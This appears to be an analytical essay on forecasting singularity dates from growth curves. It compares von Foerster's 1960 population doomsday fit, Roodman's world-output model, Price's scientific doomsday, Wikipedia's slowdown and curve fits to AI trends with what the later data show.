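If a quantity follows a power law that diverges at a finite date, plotting its relative growth rate against its level on logarithmic axes gives a straight line of slope 1/m. For world population, the plot rises until about 1970 and then turns down, so the break is obvious. The break is harder to see in a fit to levels, because population kept rising and moving the fitted date slightly later can accommodate much of the change.

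The plot has its own weaknesses. Growth rates are noisier than levels, and an overestimated level raises apparent growth before that point and lowers it after. Averaging over longer periods reduces the noise but makes a real downturn show up later.

Forecasters using any method should say beforehand what result would make them give it up. Runchey does this for a version of Sornette's oscillating curve applied to the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The time horizon is how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete. In May 2026, Runchey promised to drop the hypothesis that this measure is approaching a singularity if a competent analyst fitted the curve within a year and found either no significant oscillations or an exponent outside the expected range. Runchey didn't attempt the fit because METR's series is too short to estimate seven parameters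 with confidence. By that standard, Johansen and Sornette's 18 population figures were also too few.

### Knowing that growth must slow doesn't tell you when

Even if early data can't reveal a ceiling, a critic may argue that every real growth curve must eventually bend. Scott Alexander answered this argument in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but denies that they do so at the moment somebody happens to analyse them. United Nations forecasters expected for years that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected the same of solar power's growth, but both trends continued. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to METR's time horizon, and the next AI model's result departed from it.

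These cases show that experts can repeatedly predict a bend too early, but not how often such predictions fail, because Alexander picked them as memorable failures. A 1960 prediction that population growth would soon stop accelerating, for example, would have been right.

Alexander prefers to base forecasts on an understanding of the process. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can forecast when the epidemic will slow, without waiting for the curve to bend. For a process nobody understands, he suggests Lindy's law, under which a trend should continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The reasoning is that someone who observes a trend at a random moment is unlikely to be seeing it just before it ends. If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, it should continue for about seven more years, with a 22% chance of ending within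 two.

If a trend has lasted T years, the formula puts the chance that it lasts at least y more at T/(T + y). For seven years and two more, that is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves the 22% chance of ending within two years. The median remaining time is seven years and the mean is infinite, but the post states the law as what happens "on average". Taking those words literally is also reasonable, and a similar formula with a mean of seven years, (T/(T + y))², raises the chance of ending within two years to 40% and lowers the median to just under three years. The choice of starting date has a smaller effect here, since counting from 2017, which the post also mentions, lowers the 22% to 18%.

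The assumption that the observer arrives at a random moment is also doubtful, because people start asking when a trend will end once it has become spectacular or once they suspect that it is slowing.

Lindy's law has a further problem when growth follows a power law towards a singularity at a fixed date. Population was about 600 million in 1600 and had been accelerating for some 360 years by 1960. Under Lindy's law, the acceleration would have been expected to last another 360 years, with only a 3% chance of ending within ten. It ended at about that time. One such miss doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but the expectation also contradicted von Foerster's curve, which reached its singularity only 66 years after 1960. Counting doublings instead of years removes the contradiction. Population had doubled about 2.3 times since 1600, and another 2.3 doublings would have taken it to 15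 billion before the singularity date. This forecast would have been no better, since the acceleration ended before population reached four billion.

Lindy's law is therefore a reasonable default for a steady exponential that nobody understands, but a poor one for a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Astral Codex Ten makes a stronger point when it asks anyone who says that AI progress will stop short of a certain level to present a model, or to explain why we should expect an early end when we don't know. People who quote a singularity date should give the same kind of explanation.

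## World population and output against their fitted dates

Von Foerster's date for infinite population, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the actual population as around 8.3 billion. Few fitted singularity dates have passed, and von Foerster's curve can be compared with 66 years of later data.

### The 1960 fit

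*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from births minus deaths per person. In most species this rate falls as numbers rise, because animals that can't coordinate have to compete for food. People can communicate and form coalitions, so von Foerster and colleagues treated humanity as a single player in a game against nature, and assumed that this player gets stronger as it gains members. They therefore let the rate rise as a power of the population, N, which makes N follow a power law in the time left before a particular date.

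They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, from sources such as encyclopedias, almanacs and a United Nations bulletin, and left out any that seemed to copy another. Least squares gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The stated error is 5.5 years either way for the date and 0.009 for the exponent, so the growth is hyperbolic for practical purposes. The r.m.s. gap between the curve and the data is about 7%.

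The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster picked the 13th as a joke because it was his birthday. The date's stated error range runs from 2021 to 2032, so the exact day was never a serious prediction. Moving the singularity to 2032 wouldn't fix the formula, which would still give about 33 billion people today with the other constants unchanged.

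Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought that in 1960 they could predict it to within about ten, because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. These figures show how precisely each person could have located the date if the formula was true, but not whether it was true. The 4% has the same weakness as the percentage in Johansen and Sornette's rounding argument, because it depends on counting years from the birth of Christ.

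The early data were also weak. For the year 0, the formula gives 95 million people, less than a third of the 300 million that Johansen and Sornette used. The 7% describes how well the curve matched the estimates von Foerster and colleagues had found, some of which were probably far too low.

### How the forecasts turned out

The table compares the formula with current United Nations estimates, in billions. The last column shows an exponential that continues the 1950s growth rate of 1.9% a year.

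| Year | 1960 formula | UN estimate | Steady 1.9% from 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.4 |

The formula beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates its failure to around 1993, when population, which had been ahead of the forecast, began to fall behind it. In the abstract of his talk *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms puts population ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date.

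The curve's first doubling after 1960 took half the time left before the fitted date and ended in 1993. The formula was roughly right through that doubling and failed as soon as it predicted a much faster second one. The steady exponential did better in every decade, so the formula's good forecasts up to 1990 are no evidence that growth was still accelerating. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the exponential's 1.9% rate comes from modern estimates of the 1950s that nobody had in 1960, but it does show that the formula could look right with little acceleration.

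Growth rates show the failure much earlier than levels do.

| Decade | Yearly growth on the 1960 formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010–2020 | 8.9% | 1.2% |

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper proposing the formula came out. By the mid-1970s it had dropped below the rate the formula required. Population stayed near the curve for almost two more decades because it was about 12% ahead of the curve by 1970, and slower growth took that long to use up the lead. Judged by population size, the formula would still have looked successful in 1990, more than 20 years after the acceleration behind it had ended.

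The growth rate therefore peaked about 60 years before the singularity date, and the level fell below the curve 33 years before it. Both gaps are much larger than the stated error of 5.5 years. That error covers uncertainty about where the fitted curve diverges, but not the chance that the process would change.

### Fewer children

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, part of a pattern demographers call the demographic transition. At first, birth and death rates are both high and population grows slowly. Then better food, sanitation and medicine lower the death rate while families stay large, and growth speeds up. Later the birth rate falls too, and growth slows again.

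In the middle of the twentieth century, much of the world was in the fast-growing stage, which explains why population ran ahead of von Foerster's curve in the 1960s. Falling death rates couldn't have sustained that surge for long. The birth rate in 1960 was about 35 a year for every thousand people, and at that rate population could have grown by only about 3.5% a year even if nobody had died. The formula requires faster growth than that from the end of the 1990s onwards, so people would have needed ever larger families to stay on the curve.

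Instead, families shrank from an average of about five children per woman in the 1960s to between 2.2 and 2.3 today, according to United Nations estimates. Replacement, the level at which a population eventually stops growing, is about 2.1. Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that fertility is below replacement in almost every country in the Americas, Europe, and southern and eastern Asia, and is falling quickly in most of Africa.

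Population keeps growing in the meantime because earlier large families left the world with many young adults. Even if each couple has only two children, births outnumber deaths until those adults grow old. This delay is another reason population size was a late indicator of the change.

Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributed to smaller families. The causes they usually cite are contraception, girls' schooling, lower child mortality, and the move to cities, where children cost more and earn less. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) tentatively suggests that rising average education ended the accelerating phase of world population growth around 1970.

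A woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, explained part of this to von Foerster within weeks of the paper's publication, in a letter that MacEachern (2026) found in von Foerster's archive and discusses in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. She had read about the paper in *Time*, and was pregnant again in middle age, with two teenage daughters. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation "would soon be regulated", but that unreliable birth control and the law gave them no real choice. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. One letter doesn't establish why fertility fell across the world, but it describes a cause that isn't included in a curve fitted to headcounts.

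### Food and space were not the limit

Population left the fitted curve, so the general objection to singularity dates was correct. But running out of food or space, the reason critics of unlimited growth usually gave, doesn't explain when it left. When growth began to slow, fertility was lowest in rich countries, where food was most plentiful, and the world produces more food per person today than it did in 1960.

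Von Foerster and colleagues expected food to keep up with population. They argued that technology had been adequate for over 100 generations and would remain so for at least three more, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". DeGeurin points out that they were mostly right about food.

A shortage of standing room can't explain why population growth slowed when it did. Under the 1960 formula, and with the land area given in the paper, each person would still have at least a square metre of dry land until about 11 hours before the singularity. If standing room had been the only limit, the curve would have been accurate until the last day. People would have run out of many other things first, but population was nowhere near any limit of this kind when growth began to slow.

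Forecasters who included a ceiling in their models have mostly set it too low. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* describes how population passed, without pause, each carrying capacity that the biologist Raymond Pearl and others predicted. A newer model, in *Footprints to singularity* (2021), combines accelerating growth with the depletion of ecosystems. It gives an 80% chance that population would be between 7.0 and 7.5 billion in 2020 and would peak between 2018 and 2023, at 7.2 to 7.6 billion. The United Nations estimate for 2020 is 7.9 billion, and population was still rising after 2023.

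A critic in 1960 could have been right that the acceleration would soon end but wrong about why. Physical ceilings set a latest possible date for a slowdown, but people can change their behaviour long before they reach one. This weakens the defence that the curve will stay accurate for a long way if the ceiling is distant. It doesn't make the critics' forecasts any better, since most of them expected a physical limit, rather than a change in behaviour, to end the acceleration.

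One could still argue that technological growth itself caused the slowdown. Technology raised incomes, kept children alive, lengthened schooling and produced reliable contraception, all of which probably led people to have fewer children. On this view, the growth of knowledge first strengthened the feedback between people and ideas and later broke it. A model would then need a term for the effect of prosperity on births, and fitting that term would require data from countries that had already been through the demographic transition. France and a few others had such data well before 1960.

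### What the 1960 authors expected

It's hard to tell how seriously von Foerster meant the paper. He had trained as a magician, and MacEachern notes that he never said he was joking, defended the paper against critics and never wrote about demography again. In an early draft, humanity would "choke" to death, but he and his students changed "choke" to "be squeezed".

According to the subtitle, population becomes infinite only if it keeps growing as it did over the previous two thousand years, and the paper ends by asking people to prevent that. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population constant as a thermostat holds temperature. It would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family. They wrote that the means could include laws and heavy taxes on larger families, and expected the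 task to be "extraordinarily difficult".

The world birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, almost exactly the cut that "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" called for that year. Population is still growing because people live longer and many of them are young. No world authority imposed the cut. Some governments used coercion, most famously China with its one-child policy, but fertility also fell in countries that used none.

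Cohen, quoted in Gibbs, objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." This is true of the equation but too harsh as a description of the whole paper. The last page discusses having fewer children, though as a goal for policy rather than something already likely to happen.

Early reactions were mixed. *Time* and *The New York Times* covered the paper, and the cartoonist Walt Kelly based a series of *Pogo* strips on it. According to bdnews24, mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" in the letters pages of *Science*. In March 1961 the journal printed *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), an exchange containing letters from six people and a reply from von Foerster and his students. Von Foerster had mistaken one letter for an attack and written a withering answer, which he had to revise hurriedly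 when he learned the letter was a joke.

According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), critics objected to the exotic prediction, the lack of a model behind the formula and its "suspicious simplicity". The lack of a model is the strongest objection. The paper derives the formula from an assumption about cooperation, but it doesn't independently measure how much cooperation adds to growth, and a good fit to 24 rough estimates couldn't provide that measurement.

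In 2026, *Science* published an article about von Foerster's paper, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, by the economist Javier Birchenall. Rocha (2026) replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. He agrees that Birchenall fairly describes the innovative model, its early successes and its final failure, but thinks he misses the joke. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says it was a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that extrapolating from the past is hopeless when a system can regulate itself. Its practical message was that people should act before finite resources forced them to.

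Rocha is probably right that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population. It is less clear that he expected humanity to regulate itself in time. The paper calls for such regulation but also describes a gap between births and deaths that was "widening every minute". MacEachern, who has read the archive, doesn't think the letters settle what von Foerster intended.

The joke matters less for judging the curve. Whatever its authors believed, the paper gave a formula with a date and a margin of error, and later writers treated both as a serious result. bdnews24 reports that the equation appeared in textbooks, before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 and in a United States Supreme Court abortion case in 1971. Researchers today sometimes state more explicitly whether they are making a forecast. Alessio Zaccone, whose model with Kostya Trachenko includes a scenario in which population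 crashes by 2064, stressed in Gizmodo's *The global population could crash by 2064, new model suggests* that this is "not a forecast".

### Refitting population with later data

Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* repeats the 1960 exercise with figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and describes four stages. Population first grew exponentially but extremely slowly, at about 1% every 30 years. Growth then gradually became superexponential, but not yet hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth began only around 1700, with a projected singularity in 2030. In the twenty-first century, the data have deviated from that curve too.

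Yakovenko connects the hyperbolic stage to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. The evidence is a straight-line relation between population and the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether fuel use drove population growth or the reverse. Two quantities that both accelerate for three centuries will often correlate, and larger populations burn more fuel whatever causes them to grow.

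The refit nevertheless weakens one argument in the 1960 paper. If the hyperbola began in 1700 and not at the time of Christ, von Foerster and colleagues had about 260 years of relevant data, and their 67-year extrapolation was about 26% of that span, not 4%. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* also finds that a hyperbola describes population best over a limited period, of about 290 years, which ended roughly six decades ago. *Global population* (2024), which tests the growth rate directly instead of fitting levels, finds several changes in the growth pattern that a single smooth curve over two thousand years hides, including one around the fall of the Roman Empire.

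Studies of growth rates agree closely on when the hyperbola ended. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* puts the change in 1966, and *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* puts it around 1970. Dates for the singularity that the world avoided vary more. The second paper gives 2053 as the earliest date, compared with 2030 for Yakovenko and 2026 for von Foerster. The break is therefore much easier to locate than the singularity, whose date still depends on the equation even with half a century more data.

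Yakovenko's rounded version of the hyperbola already looks doubtful. It predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but DeGeurin already gives a figure of 8.3 billion. The excess alone proves little, because agencies' estimates differ by some tens of millions. The growth rate is a better test. On Yakovenko's curve, growth should have slowed to about 0.3% a year by now, but the United Nations estimates it at more than 0.8%. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

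A peak in 2030 therefore seems unlikely, although a later one does not. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) counted the children women had over their lifetimes and found that where this number had fallen to a low level, it had not recovered. More women were childless, and mothers had fewer children. Government incentives could change the number of births in a given year without much changing the lifetime total. If low fertility lasts, as they think likely, population growth can no longer bring back hyperbolic growth.

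### World output

The slowdown in population growth leaves open whether the economy could have kept accelerating. David Roodman examined this question in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), published by Open Philanthropy, using estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Output is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year.

Von Foerster treated departures from his curve as errors around a fixed path. Roodman instead built random shocks into growth itself. A plague or a lucky run of inventions changes the level of output, and the new level affects all later growth. His model therefore produces a range of possible futures, each with its own date at which output becomes infinite. In the fit to the full record, the median date is 2047. The strength of the feedback, δ, is about 0.55, so the exponent m is about 1.8.

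Roodman took the divergence as a sign that an economy with such strong feedback is unstable and may not settle into steady growth, not as a forecast of infinite output. He also warned that the model leaves out natural resources, and showed that if growth uses up something it depends on, the same kind of feedback can end in collapse. Growth was faster during the Industrial Revolution, and slower in recent decades, than the model predicted from earlier data.

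That last caveat is the most serious. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, and has averaged about 3% since. Output has risen roughly fivefold since 1970, which, with a δ of 0.55, should have multiplied the growth rate by about 2.4, but the growth rate fell. A smooth power law with m = 1.8 and a singularity in 2047 implies output growth of 2.4% a year in 1970, 6.5% in 2019 and almost 9% today. Actual growth was well above this curve in 1970 and is now far below it, as happened with population.

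Random shocks in the model can account for some of this. But the model draws each period's shock independently, so it can explain half a century of slow growth only as a long series of unusually low shocks. A lasting change in the process is a simpler explanation, and slower population growth is part of that change. Population growth contributed about 2 percentage points to output growth in the 1960s and contributes about 1 now, which accounts for around half of the slowdown. The other half came from slower growth in output per person, which falling fertility doesn't directly explain.

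Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so economic historians estimate ancient output largely by multiplying population by an income close to subsistence. The output series therefore repeats the population series for most of the twelve thousand years, and its hyperbolic shape provides little independent confirmation. Modern output, which economists measure far better, hasn't followed that shape since about 1970.

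Scott Alexander's *1960* connects the two slowdowns. Once richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people, more output no longer brought proportionally more inventors, and the singularity was "cancelled". He suggests that AI could restore the link if money can buy researchers directly. Half a century of slower growth doesn't rule that out, but a forecast for 2047 has to rest on evidence about machines, because the human population no longer grows as the curve requires. Growth on the smooth version of Roodman's curve passes 10% a year in 2029.

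## Counts of papers, articles and other records of knowledge

World population no longer follows the curve fitted to it, but knowledge could in principle keep accelerating even if population does not. The number of published papers is one of the measures proposed in the phase-transition hypothesis, and researchers' counts cover a long enough period to check whether it has grown along a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date.

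### Price's scientific doomsday

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist and historian of science, pioneered the study of science by counting its papers. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, first published under a shorter title in 1963, he estimated that science had grown by about five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, in three centuries. He argued that it couldn't grow by another two, because there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", and society would have to spend twice as much money on them as it had (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*). He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. He was more tentative about whether the slowdown had already begun. The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth* quotes him as saying it was "just possible" that the previous 250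 years had been an "adolescent stage".

Price worried about exponential growth, which has no singularity date. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) explained why the percentage rate of growth should stay constant. The average paper is cited about once a year, and a new paper contains about 12 citations. There is therefore about one new paper a year for every 12 existing papers, which is growth of about 8%, however large the literature is.

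Price expected this growth to level off along a logistic curve. He thought science in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind its old trend since about 1950. He also held that the transition from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, whatever the height of the ceiling. So with doubling times of 10 to 15 years, he expected growth in those countries to virtually break down between 1980 and 1995. He expected developing countries to keep world science growing at the old rate.

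The rule follows from the logistic equation if the transition runs from 10% of the ceiling to 50%, which takes ln 9/r, or 3.2 doubling times. Going from 10% to 90% takes twice as long and would put the breakdown between about 2013 and 2045, so the forecast depends on which endpoint counts as the breakdown.

### The later record

Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) call Price's doomsday "a strikingly false prediction" in *Is More Science Really Less Science?*. By 2020, mainstream journals in science, technology and medicine were publishing more than 3.5 million research papers a year. That figure excludes predatory journals, which do little or no checking of what they print.

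Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases of publications and let the growth rate change from one period to the next.

| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The doubling time since 1952 is within Price's range of 10 to 15 years, so world science kept growing at its old rate, as he expected in 1965. His forecast for the leading countries was less accurate, at least for Britain. British publications grew by 8.65% a year from 1959 to 1983 and by 6.42% a year after that. This slowdown came within the period Price had forecast, but growth did not break down, since publications still doubled every 11 years at the lower rate.

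Price's doomsday argument is still untested. Baker and colleagues are right that no crisis of quantity has arrived, but Price wrote in 1963 that doomsday was "less than a century" away, which allows until 2063. At 5.08% a year, the literature grew about fifteenfold between 1963 and 2018 and would reach a hundred times its 1963 size in about 2056. If scientists multiply as fast as papers, their number has so far grown by only one of the two orders of magnitude that Price thought impossible.

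The limit on the number of researchers still matters, because growth in papers has come mostly from growth in the number of people writing them. Bornmann and colleagues cite Fanelli and Larivière's finding that individual scientists don't publish more than they used to, after adjusting for co-authorship. Baker and colleagues explain the continued growth by the worldwide expansion of universities, which effectively raised the limit by training and employing far more researchers than Price foresaw.

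The number of papers can't grow exponentially forever. World population now grows by less than 1% a year. If the number of papers keeps growing by 5% a year and output per researcher stays the same, researchers' share of the population has to rise by about 4% a year. Starting from one person in 1,000, everybody would be a researcher in about 170 years. Growth has to slow before then unless machines write the papers, but this limit alone would allow several more generations of exponential growth.

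Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, argued that science had stopped expanding about 25 years earlier. The publication record shows no break around 1970, although jobs or funding could have stalled without one. A slowdown would also appear only gradually in the counts by Bornmann and colleagues, because they include all the papers published up to each year, not just that year's papers. If the total is growing at 5% a year and yearly output stops rising, the total will still be growing at 4% five years later.

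### Did science grow faster than exponentially?

The strongest claim of acceleration is second-hand. Johansen and Sornette report that the bibliometrician Anthony van Raan found that European scientific production had grown "much faster than exponentially" since the sixteenth century. But according to *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), van Raan reported growth of about 10% a year from 1800 to the mid-1990s, and growth at a steady percentage rate is exponential.

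Van Raan counted references instead of papers, using the papers from a recent year and counting how many of their references pointed to each earlier year. Bornmann and Mutz did the same with 755 million references. Their count grew by less than 1% a year until about 1750, by just under 3% until the period between the world wars, and by about 8% from then until the start of this century. The rate roughly tripled each time, which looks superexponential, but the number of papers in the same database grew by only about 3% a year between 1980 and 2012.

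Bornmann and Mutz suggest that the gap arises because the database covers only part of the literature and because scientists lose interest in older papers, so that references understate how much people used to publish. This loss of interest can have a large effect. If the number of papers grows at a rate g and each paper's chance of being cited falls at a rate a per year, references grow at g + a. Price reported that the two rates are almost equal. Real growth of 5% would then appear as 10%, the figure Bornmann and Mutz attribute to van Raan.

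Ageing can even create a false singularity. Suppose papers grow exponentially, but the chance of citing one falls as a power of its age, 1/age^k. If someone counts the references in year Y, the number pointing to an earlier year y grows at the rate

g + k/(Y − y)

With g = 4% and k = 1, the count grows at 5% a year a century before Y, at 9% twenty years before and at 14% ten years before. The last term has the same form as m/(tc − t), so the curve approaches infinity at Y, the year of the reference count. In practice it turns down a few years earlier because new papers need time to attract citations, and this downturn could easily be mistaken for finite-size rounding.

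Direct counts of papers don't show steady acceleration. Growth was faster between 1815 and 1881 than it has been since 1952. A power law through the first and last rates in the table would have an exponent of about 16 and a singularity around the year 2310. But it would put growth in the mid-nineteenth century at 3.5%, when the actual rate was 5.6%. The early figures are uncertain because only one of the four databases reaches back to the seventeenth century, and Bornmann and colleagues estimated the missing values in the others.

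Bornmann and colleagues also compared a single exponential with a single logistic curve. The exponential fitted the data for all publications better, and they rejected the logistic, although it did slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. Exponentials whose rate changes from period to period fitted much better than either. The choice between one exponential and one logistic curve therefore matters less than the changes in the rate, which they link to industrialisation, depressions and wars.

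### Wikipedia's slowdown

Wikipedia is a much clearer case of saturation. It began in 2001, and early studies found that its articles and editors were growing exponentially. *The Singularity is Not Near*, a 2009 paper by Suh, Convertino and colleagues at the Palo Alto Research Center, analysed 224 million edits to the English edition and found that this growth had ended abruptly. The number of people who edited at least once in a month peaked at 820,532 in March 2007 and then fluctuated between 650,000 and 810,000. The number of edits stopped growing at about the same time. *American Libraries* reports that new articles peaked at about 60,000 a month in 2007 and then fell by about a third.

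Suh and colleagues compared Wikipedia's editors to a natural population that is running short of resources. Volunteers had already written the easy articles, and the remaining topics needed more expertise or effort. Scarcity increases competition in a population, so they looked for signs of conflict among editors. Excluding vandalism, the share of edits that other editors reversed rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 5.8% in 2008. Occasional editors had their work reversed more often than prolific ones, and the gap was widening. The share of new pages that survived fell from 78% in 2005 to 72% by the end of 2007.

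This evidence fits a shortage of topics, but it also fits a community that had become less welcoming. Suh and colleagues measured the resistance to new edits, but acknowledged that the shortage of easy topics was speculation. Halfaker and colleagues argued in 2013 that stricter quality control had caused the decline. *Is English Wikipedia’s ‘rise and decline’ typical?* extended that analysis to 769 other large wikis, and the results supported it. If quality control was the main cause, growth was limited mainly by how the community treated newcomers rather than by the supply of knowledge.

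The timing is also open to dispute. Stolfi's *A Two-Phase Model for Wikipedia Growth* (2009) describes the article count with two exponential phases and a fairly sharp change between them, centred on January 2006. That is over a year before the number of editors peaked, and within weeks of a rule that stopped unregistered users from creating articles. The rule can't fully explain the change, because Stolfi's transition lasts a year and so began before the rule did. Still, a change of regime fits Stolfi's model better than a gradual approach to a ceiling.

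Wikipedia contributors had fitted logistic curves with ceilings of 3, 3.5 and 4 million articles, which Suh and colleagues reproduced. These curves can be checked against the English edition's later milestones. The last two columns below are calculated from the dates.

| Articles | Reached | Net additions per month since the previous row | Yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | August 2009 | | |
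| 4 million | July 2012 | 29,000 | 9.9% |
| 5 million | November 2015 | 25,000 | 6.8% |
| 6 million | January 2020 | 20,000 | 4.3% |
| 7 million | May 2025 | 16,000 | 2.9% |

Wikipedia passed the lowest ceiling two months before Suh and colleagues presented their paper, and the highest less than three years afterward. But they were right that growth was slowing, since additions have kept falling.

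The growth rate has fallen less and less steeply as the number of articles has risen, whereas on a logistic curve it would fall in a straight line. A line through the first two growth rates in the table reaches zero at about 6.6 million articles, a line through the next pair at 7.3 million, and a line through the last pair at 8.5 million. A logistic curve fitted at each stage would therefore have needed a higher ceiling each time. Suh and colleagues allowed for this, because the world keeps producing new things to write about, and sketched a version of the curve in which the ceiling rises over time.

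Their resource analogy can also exaggerate the outcome. Time's *Is Wikipedia a Victim of Its Own Success?* reports that Ed Chi, one of the paper's authors, saw the slowdown as the Web's first major ecosystem collapse, and compares the editors to rabbits that multiply until they have stripped a prairie. Unlike the grass that rabbits eat, a written article remains available. If the number of editors levels off and each keeps writing at the same pace, the encyclopedia grows linearly. It shrinks only if people delete articles faster than they write them.

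### A singularity in papers about "emergence"

Of the five AI series in Cam Pedersen's half-joking essay of February 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, only the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous twelve months pointed to a date, in 2034. Pedersen fitted each series with

x = k/(ts − t) + c

where ts is the singularity date, and k and c adjust the curve to the scale of the series. For each candidate date, the computer finds the best k and c and records how well the curve fits. If the series really bends towards a date, the fit should be best near that date and worse on either side.

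For the other four series, the fit kept improving as the date ts moved later. When ts is very far away, the part of the hyperbola that covers the data is almost straight, so a later date always fits better if the series doesn't bend upwards.

The essay humorously concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates, but most of the series could hardly have supported any other conclusion.

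| Series | Problem |
|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models | can't exceed 100% |
| Share of code written by AI, from figures for the assistant Copilot | can't exceed 100%, and has only two data points |
| Time between major model releases | can't fall below zero |
| Tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys | Pedersen took the logarithm first, so a straight line means exponential growth |

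Two points determine k and c exactly, so the Copilot series fits any date perfectly. In the price series, a machine that gets cheaper by the same percentage every year is not improving at a constant rate in the ordinary sense. Pedersen admits several of these problems. After a reader found errors in three of the exam scores, he corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because the exam scores had no effect on it.

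The count of papers can't follow its curve to 2034 either. Papers about emergence are a subset of AI papers, so their number has a ceiling. Suppose they make up 1% of AI papers eight years before the singularity. Ignoring the constant c, a hyperbola grows a hundredfold by the time a hundredth of those eight years, about a month, is left. If the total number of AI papers stayed the same, every one of them would then have to be about emergence. A growing total would delay this by a few weeks at most.

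Other limits would probably take effect well before that. With a year to go, the count would have to double in six months and then again in three, but researchers need months to do an experiment and write it up. The number of researchers is also limited, and they can't all work on one subject. The count can also fall while research on the same behaviour continues to grow, because once a phenomenon is familiar, authors stop remarking on it or use more specific names for it.

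### Output, attention and knowledge

A count of papers measures output, or how much people write. The number of Wikipedia's editors, or of papers that use a fashionable word, is closer to a measure of attention. The models of people and ideas need a measure of knowledge, because knowledge makes further growth possible. Output, attention and knowledge can change independently. For example, the number of Wikipedia's editors stopped growing in 2007, but the number of articles has more than doubled since 2009.

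The number of new articles or papers can level off while knowledge keeps growing. After 2007, Wikipedia's editors made about as many edits a month as before but created fewer new articles. Some of the other editing went into arguments and maintenance, but some of it must have improved existing articles, which an article count doesn't measure. Similarly, in science, a theory that explains a hundred separate results may add only one paper to the count, and may even make some later papers unnecessary.

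More publications also don't necessarily mean more usable knowledge, as Bornmann and colleagues warn. Scientists can divide one finding among several papers, a practice critics call publishing the "least publishable unit". Price estimated that if the world had 30,000 scientific journals, about 175 of them would contain half the papers but 70 to 80% of the important content. If so, adding thousands of minor journals would raise the count much more than it raised knowledge.

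Researchers disagree about whether papers are becoming less disruptive and new ideas rarer on a large scale. Some people read several large studies, including work by Park and colleagues in 2023, as evidence that this is happening. Baker and colleagues cite these studies but reject that reading, arguing that science has become larger and more specialised without declining. Publication counts can't settle the disagreement, because both sides accept that the number of papers is rising.

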